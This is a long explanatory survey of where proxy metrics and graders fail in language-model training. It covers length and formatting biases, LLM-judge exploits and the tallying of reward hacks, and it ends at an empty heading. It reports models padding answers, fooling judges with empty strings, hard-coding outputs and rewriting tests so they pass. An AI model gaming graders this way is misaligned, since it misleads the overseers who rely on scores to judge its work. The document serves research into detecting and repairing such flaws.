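# Systematic regularities in where proxy metrics fail

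## Graders, their flaws and the search for exploits

A proxy metric stands in for something that is too vague or takes too much work to measure directly, as an exam mark stands in for what a student has learned. Developers of language models depend on proxies because even a small training run produces tens of thousands of answers, too many for people to judge carefully. Bad work sometimes scores highly on a proxy, and a model trained on the score tends to produce more of whatever scores highly.

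Length is the standard example. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight chat model, to score well with Skywork-Reward-V2, a neural network that rates the quality of an answer to a question with a single number. The model's average answer on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens (words or pieces of words), while its length-adjusted win rate there fell from 40.1% to 33.9%. On Arena-Hard, a second chat benchmark, which the team scored without a length correction, its score rose from 66.6 to 85.8, so anyone who looked only at that result would have thought the model had improved greatly.

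The model could improve without the padding. When Li and colleagues repeated the training with a reward that shrank as answers grew, the Arena-Hard score was the same (85.9), answers were about 40% shorter, and the adjusted AlpacaEval win rate rose to 44.1%. So the original run had taught the model something useful, but had also taught it to write at great length because length raised the reward. The damage also varies. With the larger Qwen3-8B, answers again roughly doubled in length, yet the adjusted win rate rose slightly. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls the exploitation of writing style, above all length, the most common form of reward hacking.

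The **target** is what one cares about, which in the Qwen case is answers that are more useful to people. The **proxy** is the measure used in its place, and the **grader** is whatever produces the proxy score, here the Skywork network. A **flaw** is a property of the grader that makes it score some class of bad work too highly. An **exploit** is a single piece of work that gets a high score through a flaw without meeting the target, so a long answer that deserves its score is not an exploit. **Reward hacking** is a model's use of exploits to gain reward, with or without intent.

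The general idea is older than language models. Goodhart's law, which began as a remark about economic policy, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. (In that saying "target" means the number people chase, which is the proxy in the terms above.) Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, use the four-way split of the law that Manheim and Garrabrant proposed:

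- *Regressional*: picking the highest score also picks the luckiest errors in the score.
- *Extremal*: a link between proxy and target that holds for ordinary work breaks down for extreme work.
- *Causal*: proxy and target went together only because something else drove both, so pushing up the proxy leaves the target where it was.
- *Adversarial*: someone who knows the measure works against it.

Padded answers could come from more than one of the four mechanisms. If careful writers tend to write both more and better, padding looks like the causal one, but Ulurmak and Kurban warn that a symptom alone does not identify the mechanism.

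### How the graders work

A **reward model** is a neural network trained on human or AI preferences to give a response a score. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, which turns two scores into a probability that answer A beats answer B:

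P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Only the difference between the scores counts. A gap of 1 means A wins about 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means about 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. The formula ignores why an answer won, and many different scoring rules fit the same choices. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that more data of the same sort does not show which rule is right, so the model can mistake a feature that merely accompanies quality for quality itself. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on WebGPT, a set of about 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to questions. It agreed with the human choice 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, and its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length.

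An **LLM judge** is a language model with a grading prompt. Lambert reprints a well-known prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. The judge receives the user's question and two answers, then gives a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or tie. The prompt's designers expected judges to be swayed by length, the order of the answers and the assistants' names, so they included instructions to ignore them. Other judges compare a single answer with a reference solution and return "correct" or "incorrect". In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) gave seven judges strings that contain no answer. One, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, accepted a lone "{" as correct on 63% of 471 maths problems. Its accuracy on a model's ordinary answers was 0.979, so high accuracy on ordinary answers is weak evidence of how a grader treats unusual ones.

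A **test suite** is a list of inputs together with the behaviour a correct program should show on each. A script runs the submitted code on every input, and the code passes if all the results match. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, class such checks as rule-based rewards, as opposed to learned ones. A rule doesn't reward prose for being long or flattering, but it covers only what someone thought to write down, so a sorting function tested on three lists will pass if it looks up three stored answers. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on cases where leading models exploited visible tests or the scoring machinery instead of doing the task. They treat these as examples under particular conditions and make no claim about how often such exploits occur.

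A **human rater** sees a question and two answers and picks the better one, sometimes with a grade for how much better. According to Lambert, developers mostly discard the grade and keep the choice. The rater's choice is itself a proxy, because the target is whether the answer is right and useful, and the rater can judge only what they can tell from reading it. "Human preference" data is often even less direct. Of the three preference datasets Singhal and colleagues used, only WebGPT had people labelling answers for the purpose. Another inferred preferences from upvotes on the question site Stack Exchange. For the third, a language model followed instructions to write worse answers, and the dataset's makers labelled those as rejected.

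### How searchers find exploits

A flaw in a grader does no harm until some process finds outputs that trigger it. A **searcher** is any process that looks for high-scoring outputs, whether or not anyone intends it to look for flaws.

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest search method. The model writes n answers to a prompt, the grader scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. The model never changes, so the search can find only the kinds of answers it already writes occasionally. If one answer in twenty is padded, eight samples will include a padded one about a third of the time. Singhal and colleagues tried a deliberately crude version that always picked the longest of eight answers. On WebGPT questions, simulated raters preferred that answer to an ordinary one 48% of the time, so picking by length gave no improvement.

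Reinforcement learning (RL) changes the model. The model in training, the **policy**, writes answers, the grader scores them, and a small adjustment to the network's weights makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This repeats for hundreds or thousands of rounds. Most recipes add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because the reward is, as Lambert writes, "at best a proxy objective". When Singhal and colleagues ran RL on WebGPT with a reward that measured only closeness to a set length, the win rate reached 56%, against 58% with the full learned reward model. The answers were shorter than those picked as the longest of eight, which had gained nothing. The result therefore depends on the search method as well as the grader. The researchers suspect that the drift penalty steered the policy away from repetitive filler and towards more descriptive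 writing.

Much current training, including the Qwen runs above, uses a form of RL called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy generates a group of answers, often eight or sixteen, and the grader scores them all. Training then reinforces each answer according to its *advantage*, which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's spread.

This removes the need for the second large network that older methods train to estimate a baseline, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains. It also means that the policy learns nothing from a group whose answers all succeed or all fail, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out. With pass/fail scoring and groups of eight, an exploit that is the only accepted answer gets an advantage of about 2.5, while one accepted alongside five honest answers gets about 0.5. Exploits therefore get the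 largest advantage on problems the policy cannot solve. Lyu and colleagues found the same pattern in training. When an LLM judge was the only source of reward, exploits took hold on hard problems but never on easy ones.

The loop also continues after a developer closes off one flaw. Lamparth and colleagues trained a different small model, Llama-3.2-3B, against a Skywork reward model from the same series and subtracted a penalty for every token. Answers got shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and got more factual questions wrong. Neither of these changes appeared without the penalty.

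Agents (models that act over many steps, usually with tools) and people can also find exploits by reading the grader's code or instructions, or watching how it responds, and reasoning about what it will accept. This can still take several attempts. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had five models play a series of text games in which a hack was available, with their experience of earlier games still in view. Three of the models hacked, often only after several games, some won and some lost. Once they had used the hack, they almost always used it again. The other two models never hacked in that set-up.

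### Blind search and search with a prior

These searchers differ in what they expect before their first try. A blind searcher has no reason to try one output before another. A searcher with a **prior** considers some kinds of flaw more likely than others before testing the grader at hand. For example, an auditor who has seen ten reward models overrate long answers will test the eleventh for that flaw right away. An RL run has almost no prior about flaws, since it tries whatever the policy already tends to write.

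Whether training finds a judge's flaws can depend on how often the model already produces answers that exploit them. Lyu and colleagues started with a model that produced any of fourteen known judge-fooling patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers. Three control runs of 300 steps each, against the most easily fooled judge in the set, ended with no exploitation, although a person who had read the earlier papers on fooling judges would probably have found a working string within a few tries. The researchers then gave the policy a crude prior by planting the patterns in its fine-tuning data, each at between 0.3% and 4% of the examples. Exploitation took hold in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems, and which pattern took hold depended on its *exposure*, the rate at which the policy produced it times the rate at which the judge accepted it.

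A prior drawn from past graders helps find exploits only if real flaws are regular. Averaged over every possible pattern of flaws, no order of guesses finds an exploit sooner than any other. This is a case of the "no free lunch" theorems, which Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved for search in general in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*.

The theorem depends on a symmetry among possible graders. Suppose a grader has a hundred possible tricks, exactly one of which works, and each is equally likely to be that one. Trying them one by one takes 50.5 tries on average, whether the search starts with length, with flattery or at random. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition for all search orders to perform equally well on average: reshuffling which outputs get which scores must always yield an equally probable grader.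 Real graders should easily violate this condition, since it is enough that similar outputs tend to get similar scores. A reward model that overrates one padded answer, for example, probably overrates the next. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) objects more bluntly that the set of all possible functions is enormous and many of them would never come up in a real problem.

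Wolpert (2020) replies to that objection in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, arguing that showing some problems are more likely than others is not enough to determine which search to use. A search does well to the extent that it matches the problems that occur. For example, a searcher who always starts with long answers would do worse than chance against graders that overrate short ones.

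This depends on two empirical questions. The first is how regular the flaws of real graders are, meaning whether a few kinds account for most of them, whether the same kinds recur across graders, and whether those kinds persist after graders are repaired. The second is how much sooner a searcher finds an exploit if they know the usual kinds of flaw.

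## What it means for flaws to be regular

A searcher benefits most from a grader's mistakes when it can cause them on purpose. Suppose two graders each have a **false-positive rate** (FPR) of 5%, meaning they accept 5% of wrong answers. Grader A errs at random, so any wrong answer has a 1-in-20 chance of passing. Grader B accepts every wrong answer that opens with "Final check complete" and rejects the rest. In the developer's test data, 5% of wrong answers open that way.

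Someone with only wrong answers to submit needs about 20 tries per question to get one past grader A (1 ÷ 0.05), and success on one question doesn't help with the next. The first success against grader B also takes about 20 tries, but once the searcher works out which opening words caused it, every further question takes one. Over 100 questions, the searcher needs about 2,000 tries against A and 120 against B. If the two graders treat correct answers alike, their measured accuracy is the same. B could even look better if fewer wrong answers opened with those words. If only one in 10,000 did, B's measured false positive rate would be 0.01%, but someone who knew the phrase could still get a wrong answer to any question past it.

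*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders in RL, distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, not on the question or the answer's wording. It is systematic if its probability also depends on some other property of the answer, such as whether it contains a keyword. Random acceptances of wrong answers narrow the average reward gap between right and wrong answers, but they don't favour any particular kind of wrong answer, so the policy can't learn to exploit them.

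The experiments in the survey mostly support this. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a maths benchmark when researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, against 75.9% with clean rewards. In an experiment on simple arithmetic tasks, a policy trained with an accurate checker solved 85.6%, while one whose checker also rewarded the word "python" ended up solving 0.6%. But random error isn't always mild. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when researchers reversed only 30% of the rewards. Not every systematic error is useful to a searcher, either. The policy in the arithmetic experiment did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. And one maths checker accepts answers that are off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more, which helps only a searcher who already has nearly the right number.

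Real graders with nearly equal accuracy can also differ in how easily a cue sways them. Zhou, Huang and colleagues started from pairs of answers that people had ranked (*Toward robust LLM-based judges*, 2026). For most cues, they rewrote the worse answer to include the cue, such as a citation or attractive formatting, and removed it from the better one. They then counted how often a grader that had originally chosen correctly switched to the worse answer. Two reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B were 83.1% and 83.0% accurate on the original pairs, but the first switched 23.3% of the time and the second 11.4%.

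Zhou and colleagues separate such biases from "judgment errors", such as accepting 7 as the square root of 36. But these errors can also be regular. A judge that cannot check square roots will reliably accept wrong ones, and a searcher can exploit that like any other flaw.

### Three senses of regularity

A **kind of flaw** is a group of flaws that share a description, such as "prefers longer answers", that someone could write down before examining a new grader. Flaws could be regular in three senses, and different evidence would count against each.

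**Concentration** means that a few kinds cover most flaws. To check this, one would collect flaws without a list of kinds in mind, sort them by similarity, and count the kinds needed to cover, say, 80% of them. If most flaws each needed a separate kind, flaws would not be concentrated.

**Recurrence** means that the same kinds of flaw appear in different graders. If kinds known from earlier graders appeared in new, separately built graders no more often than invented kinds did, that would be evidence against recurrence. The direction of the error matters, because a grader that overrates short answers is a counterexample to "prefers longer answers".

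**Persistence** means that the same kinds of flaw remain after developers try to fix them. Flaws would not be persistent if fixing one kind eliminated it for good, so that all later exploits were of other kinds. In practice, persistence may be a matter of degree. Zhou and colleagues tested an older Skywork reward model and its successor, whose developers used more and better-filtered data. Attractive formatting swayed the older model in 46.8% of cases and the newer one in 20.4%. Length swayed the older model in 22.2% of cases and the newer one in 15.5%.

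Flaws can have one of these properties without the others. If every grader had one enormous flaw, each of a different kind, each grader's flaws would be perfectly concentrated, but experience with past graders would be useless. Conversely, padding might fool every grader but account for only a small share of all flaws. That would be enough for a searcher who needs only one exploit, but a developer trying to repair everything cares much more about concentration. Persistence determines how long either of them can rely on an old list of flaws.

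### Measuring a flaw with matched pairs

To count flaws, one first needs a way to tell whether a grader has one. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, use **counterfactual pairs**, meaning two responses to the same prompt that differ, as far as possible, in one attribute only. For an attribute A, such as "quotes an official without giving a source", they compute two numbers:

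- R(A) is the reward model's score for the response with A minus its score for the response without A, averaged over all prompts and pairs.
- J(A) is the share of pairs in which a trusted judge prefers the response with A, counting a tie as half.

A is a bias of the reward model if R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5. Suppose four pairs give reward differences of +1.5, +0.8, −0.3 and +0.4, and the judge prefers the version without A three times and calls the fourth a tie. Then R(A) is 0.6 and J(A) is 0.125, counting the tie as half, so A is a bias, though with so few pairs the result could be luck. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.6 gives the response with A about a 65% chance of winning. Whether A could make a wrong answer outscore a right one depends on how much the reward model penalizes the mistake, which R(A) doesn't measure.

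The condition on J(A) is there because many attributes that raise the score also make the answer better. But the trusted judge is also a grader, and Wang and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, instead of people. If the judge and the reward model both rate answers higher for an attribute that people dislike, J(A) is above 0.5 and the flaw isn't counted. This is a problem for studying recurrence, since the measure misses flaws that the judge shares.

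Comparing the average score of ordinary answers that have an attribute with the average of those that don't isn't enough to show that the reward model responds to the attribute itself. For example, if careful writers tend to write more, a reward model that responds only to care will still give long answers higher scores. The correlation of 0.72 between reward and length that Singhal and colleagues found could therefore reflect a response to length, to something that comes with length, or to both. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) tried both this simple comparison and a controlled one on several leading reward models, and the simple one gave much larger effects for length. They suggest that reported "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of the measurement. The answers in the Qwen training runs would still have become longer, but the policy might have been adding content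 that the reward model scored highly, with length as a side effect.

The simple comparison also fails for rare attributes, because a sample of ordinary answers may contain no examples of them. Wang and colleagues considered a definition of this sort and dropped it partly for that reason.

Rewriting a text to measure the effect of one attribute introduces its own error, because the rewriter may change other things too. Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only the opening. GPT-4o also fixed the typos, and one review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which would suggest that opening with a vowel lowers the reward model's score. To correct for this, they had the rewritten review rewritten again to restore the vowel, then compared the two rewritten versions. Neither has typos and both scored −5.6, so the apparent effect of the vowel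 disappears. This method works if the rewriter makes the same incidental changes on average in both directions, and if those changes affect the score independently of the attribute.

To save money, Wang and colleagues generally compare an original response with a single rewrite, so the typo problem can still occur. They reduce the risk by using rewriting models from three companies, but if all three models tend to tidy up prose, they will all raise R(A). Tidying should also raise J(A), so it can't create a bias on its own. However, it could lift R(A) above zero for an attribute that the judge penalizes and that doesn't affect the reward model's score.

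### How tallies mislead

When people count exploits by category, much of the apparent concentration in a few categories can come from how they count.

Researchers often draw their categories from the same incidents that they then sort, so a good fit is little evidence that the categories will cover new incidents. Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) arrived at the six categories in *RH-Detect*, a benchmark for spotting reward hacks, by surveying the public datasets that they were combining. The problem is different in TRACE, a set of 517 coding-agent transcripts from Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*. They wrote the list of hacks first, had Claude generate transcripts to match it, and asked three engineers to review the results. The number of transcripts in each category therefore depends on what they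 requested and what the reviewers accepted, and can't be used to estimate how often each hack occurs in real use.

Labels also overlap. About 39% of TRACE's instances involve more than one type of hack, so any rule for choosing a single label affects the totals. When a run from another dataset, MALT, has several labels, Quan and colleagues choose one by a fixed order that puts sabotage ahead of hard-coded answers. A run with both is therefore counted as "deception" and not as hard-coding. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) also picks a main label by a fixed rule, but records the others.

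Whether we count flaws or exploits can matter even more. Suppose ten graders have one flaw each, all of different kinds. Models exploit nine of the flaws 10 times each and the tenth 900 times. The tenth kind then makes up 10% of the flaws but 91% of the exploits. Real datasets also offer a choice of unit. *Terminal Wrench* (2026), for instance, covers 331 hackable tasks and 3,632 exploit runs.

What should count as an exploit is also unclear. *Incident-Arena* (2026) separates suspicious attempts, deliberate exploits, and exploits that earned the reward. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts an agent that edits the tests as hacking even if its solution is correct. That definition makes sense for checking whether agents follow rules, but it inflates a count of what graders wrongly accept, because a correct solution meets the target.

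Finally, exploits found by a few models reflect those models' habits as well as the graders' flaws. If models usually try hard-coding first, it will be counted most often even where graders have worse flaws that no model tried to exploit. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a benchmark of tool-using agents on which DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6% and R1-Zero, a version of it with further RL, had 13.9%. They advise against pooling such rates and want each report to state what it counted, whether the model could inspect the tests, how many independent runs there were, how the researchers decided what was an exploit, and whether the behaviour continued once they closed the loophole.

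### One hack under several headings

People may classify the same hack differently. TRACE divides hacks into 54 narrow types in ten categories, and puts the categories into four groups: exploiting the tests, degrading the quality of the code, exploiting sources of information, and interfering with the running system. RH-Detect's six categories are output style gaming, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), evaluation gaming, environment exploitation, reward tampering and deception. Since RH-Detect includes TRACE's transcripts, one can compare how the two schemes classify the same hack.

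| What the model does | TRACE category | RH-Detect category for TRACE transcripts | RH-Detect category by its own definitions or for other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces a check with one that always passes | Test modification | Evaluation gaming | Reward tampering |
| Extends a time limit so that slow code passes | Test modification | Evaluation gaming | Environment exploitation |
| Pads the work to make it look better | Style manipulation | Evaluation gaming | Output style gaming |

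The mismatches arise because Quan and colleagues convert TRACE's labels by group. They relabel three of the four groups as evaluation gaming, whatever the individual hack was. This also affects the results. In their main experiments, all 334 examples under "reward tampering" come from a single dataset built around an arithmetic game. Four of the language models they tested as hack detectors were at least 98% accurate on that category, but tampering might be easy to spot in general or only in that game.

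Other schemes use different categories. *HARVE* (2026) covers reward models that read text, so it includes invented sources and confident errors but not tampering with tests. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* sorts exploits into four levels by where they act. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) has two categories, flawed rewards and loosely constrained environments, and acknowledges that the boundary between them is fuzzy.

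How broadly a category of flaw is defined can determine whether it recurs across graders. Quan and colleagues define evaluation gaming as passing an automated check without a genuine solution, which is close to the definition of an exploit, so almost any flawed automated check will show it. At the other extreme, one of TRACE's types is returning values that satisfy a checksum, which can't happen with most graders because they don't use checksums. Recurrence is informative only if the category is narrow enough to guide a search for flaws and broad enough to apply to graders nobody has examined yet.

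### A fair test

The fairest test is to fix the list of kinds of flaw first, then try it on graders that weren't used to make it. Zhou and colleagues came fairly close to this. They chose twelve kinds of bias and then tested 18 graders for them. Seven of the graders were reward models, to which only nine of the kinds applied. Length bias affected every grader, but the share of correct judgments it flipped ranged from 11.2% to 73.8%. However, the twelve kinds came from earlier research on LLM judges, so the list was not entirely independent of the graders tested.

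The study also lacks a control for the rewriting itself, which can change an answer's score even if the cue has no effect on the grader. For the better of the two equally accurate reward models, adding the cues turned 288 judgments from right to wrong and 243 from wrong to right, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.056). Much of that model's 11.4% may therefore come from the rewriting rather than the cues. A stricter test would add an equally long list of made-up kinds of flaw, such as "prefers answers that mention a colour", give both lists the same number of tries, and require the real list to do better.

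Which data counts as unseen depends on the claim being tested. Wang and colleagues fixed a final list of 17 candidate biases before scoring them on new prompts. This guards against flukes in the original prompts, but it can't show that the biases recur in other reward models because the test used the same one. Quan and colleagues ran a related test on detectors. They held out each of six datasets in turn, trained a small model to recognise hacks from the other five, and measured the chance that it would rate a random hack as more suspicious than a random clean run. Training raised that chance for five of the held-out datasets but lowered it from 0.869 to 0.729 for the sixth, School of Reward Hacks.

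## Length and formatting

Researchers have examined whether human voters, LLM judges and reward models favor long or heavily formatted answers. Because these graders work in very different ways, these biases offer an early check on whether the same flaws recur across proxy metrics.

### Why length and layout act as cues

A rater can see at a glance that an answer is long and neatly laid out, but checking whether it is right may take an hour and require knowledge the rater doesn't have. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, raters often struggle with complex answers and may pick the longer one because length seems to indicate thoroughness. This habit is reasonable as long as nobody exploits it, since careful writers tend to write more and organise their answers better.

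A reward model trained on these choices learns the same cues. The survey argues that the model then gives length too much weight, because a single score can represent length more easily than conciseness, which depends on what the question needs.

Optimisation breaks the link between a cue such as length and the quality of an answer. Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for correcting an error and 0.2 points for each extra paragraph. In ordinary answers, longer responses are mostly more careful too, so the reward model usually ranks them correctly. But a policy that can't find the error can add five paragraphs and earn the same 1 point. Once it does this on every question, length no longer indicates care.

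Singhal and colleagues (2023) showed that RL with a reward for length alone did almost as well as RL with a learned reward model. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues introduced length-controlled AlpacaEval, which estimates how often a model would win after a statistical adjustment for differences in length (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026, *One Bias After Another*). This is the adjusted win rate that fell when Qwen3-4B learned to write long answers.

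### What people vote for

Chatbot Arena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the research group behind the site tried to separate how much of a model's ranking came from style. They added a style term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B + γz))

Here z is the difference in style between the two answers and γ is the weight given to that difference. For length, z is the difference in tokens divided by the total tokens in both answers, then rescaled so that its standard deviation is 1. Twenty extra tokens therefore count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Fitting the formula to all the votes estimates each model's strength and the γ for each feature.

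Length had a γ of 0.249. Between two equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of the time. Lists, headers and bold text had values of only 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the value for lists rose to 0.111, so most of the apparent taste for lists was a taste for long answers, or for something that comes with them. Controlling for all four features moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. The site's operators later added emoji and emotional tone to the controls, in LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*

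*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) covers a much larger set of features. It analyses about 137,000 French-language votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, a similar arena run by the French government. The table shows how the odds of winning change when an answer has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival. All the estimates control for which models wrote the answers.

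| Feature | Fitted alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language features too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |

These effects are modest. With an 11% rise in the odds, the answer with more bold text wins 52.6% of otherwise even contests. In the fullest version, length raised the odds by 8.3% and a measure of varied vocabulary raised them by 16.8%, more than any formatting feature. The estimates for formatting shrink from left to right because long answers also tend to have more headers, lists and bold text, and the votes alone can't fully separate the effects of length and formatting.

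The effects also depend on the situation. Length mattered far more among short answers (+44.6%) than among long ones (+6.3%), which is consistent with voters wanting enough detail but not caring about more. Bold text raised the odds by 15.8% when people voted after one question, but by only 3.1% when they voted after a longer conversation. Voters who have seen more of a model may rely less on appearance, but people choose whether to continue, so the two groups of conversations could differ in other ways. Code blocks helped on coding questions and hurt on writing tasks.

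It is less clear whether any of this is a flaw. Both arena analyses are observational, so better models might also organise their answers better. Zilinskas and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies in which cues such as headings and emphasis helped people learn from teaching materials. Removing the effect of formatting did not bring the rankings closer to independent tests of ability, as it should have if formatting only distorted the votes. Among 38 models, the correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, was 0.717 for the raw ranking and 0.703 for the ranking adjusted for formatting. The difference is well within chance, and the index omits some of the models that moved furthest on the arena's live leaderboard. Still, nothing in this comparison supports treating the whole formatting effect as error.

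### LLM judges differ on length

Experiments can avoid part of this problem by changing length or layout while keeping the content fixed. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five LLM judges 50 pairs of answers in which one answer expanded the other to about 2.8 times its length without adding facts. An unbiased judge should call these ties. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the longer answer minus the share in which it picked the shorter one.

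Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards short answers at −0.12. Claude's score reflects a difference of only six pairs out of 50, so its sign may be due to chance, but the gap between Claude and Llama is too large to dismiss. All the judges could recognise useful length. When Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, every judge picked the complete version at least 88% of the time.

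The judges agreed more about layout. All five favoured markdown (formatting with headings, bullets and bold text) over plain prose with the same content, and their scores ranged from +0.10 for GPT-4o to +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 30 of these pairs, two people picked the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while the four judges other than GPT-4o picked it 73% to 97% of the time. Two people are too few to show what readers in general want, but if their taste is typical, most of these judges exaggerate a mild human preference.

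### Reward models that penalise length

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models and found length bias in both directions. Three models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and one from the Allen Institute for AI were at or near the top of public rankings. The fifth was an older model built on DeBERTa, a smaller language model.

Llama-3.1-8B wrote 100 solutions to each of a set of grade-school maths problems. For each problem, the researchers kept one correct and one incorrect solution, which averaged 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then lengthened the correct solution to an average of 477 words without changing the answer. Each reward model scored all three solutions. If length made no difference, the short and long correct solutions would beat the incorrect one equally often.

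| Reward model | Short correct answer beats incorrect | Long correct answer beats incorrect | Long correct answer beats incorrect, after the fix described below |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the solutions were of similar length. It scored the long correct solution above the incorrect one 83.7% of the time, but it can't have done so by recognising the right answer. A long incorrect solution would presumably have scored higher about as often.

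The four newer models were 7.5 to 25 percentage points less accurate when the correct solution was long. Penalising a 477-word answer to a school maths problem is a flaw only when the penalty outweighs correctness, so that a short wrong answer scores higher than a long right one. Fein and colleagues attribute this bias against length to overcorrection, since the newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbose answers. But the evidence compares different models, not one model before and after that curation. Stronger reward models might have learned to penalise padding anyway, or the small model that wrote the long versions might have made some of them confusing.

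The reversal also doesn't extend to all kinds of text. On RewardBench 2, a general benchmark for reward models, the same four models' scores correlated positively with length, with correlations from 0.27 to 0.47. Those figures mix answers to different prompts, and the longer answers may also have been better. But when the team compared 64 answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt, the three Skywork models still tended to score longer answers slightly higher, with average correlations between 0.07 and 0.13. This fits with Qwen3-4B's answers getting longer during training with a Skywork reward model. A grader that penalises padding in maths solutions can therefore still push a chat model towards long answers.

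### Removing length from a reward model

Fein and colleagues tried to remove the length bias without retraining the reward model. A reward model turns a question and answer into successive lists of numbers, called activations, and computes the score from the last list. That list gives the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the point moves in a particular direction as an answer gets longer, erasing its position along that direction should hide the answer's length from the final scoring step.

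To find the direction, the team averaged the activations for long correct solutions, did the same for short ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. They scaled the result to a length of 1 to get a direction p. For any new answer with activations h, the corrected activations are

h′ = h − (p · h)p

The product p · h measures how far h extends along p, and the formula subtracts that much of p from h. In two dimensions, for example, if p = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), then p · h = 2 and h′ = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along p. The reward model computes its score from h′ instead of h.

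For the four newer models, this technique narrowed the gap between short and long correct solutions while changing accuracy on the short ones by less than one point. The improvement was largest for the AllenAI model and was not statistically significant for Skywork-Llama-8B. The DeBERTa model fell to roughly chance, which supports the view that its apparent success came from length. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The same technique reduced a penalty for hedged answers but did not cleanly remove a tendency to agree with users' mistakes.

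The benefit was much smaller in an actual search. The team had a small model write 64 solutions to each maths problem and used each reward model to pick the highest-scoring one. Removing the length direction raised the average accuracy of the picks from 62.1% to 62.8%, and the whole gain came from the DeBERTa model. The newer models' scores already had almost no correlation with length among those 64 solutions. These models did have the flaw of penalising padding, but the sample probably contained few answers that triggered a large penalty.

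Other repairs can look successful but make the problem worse. An earlier method by Huang and colleagues estimates how reward varies with length across many answers and subtracts the trend. When Lamparth and colleagues re-tested it on the same five reward models, the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across all AlpacaEval answers pooled together. But a system that picks the best of several answers compares answers to the same prompt, and the length a good answer needs varies by prompt. Among answers to the same prompt, all four newer models now favoured short ones, three of them more strongly than they had favoured either short or long ones before. On maths problems, they favoured long answers, and the AllenAI model's picks became 3.6 points less accurate.

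Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on repairing such biases. None reported enough to show that its repair had removed a bias without pushing the trained model towards some other undesirable trait. The length penalty used by Lamparth and colleagues had this kind of side effect, making a model more confident and less accurate.

### Formatting depends on the question

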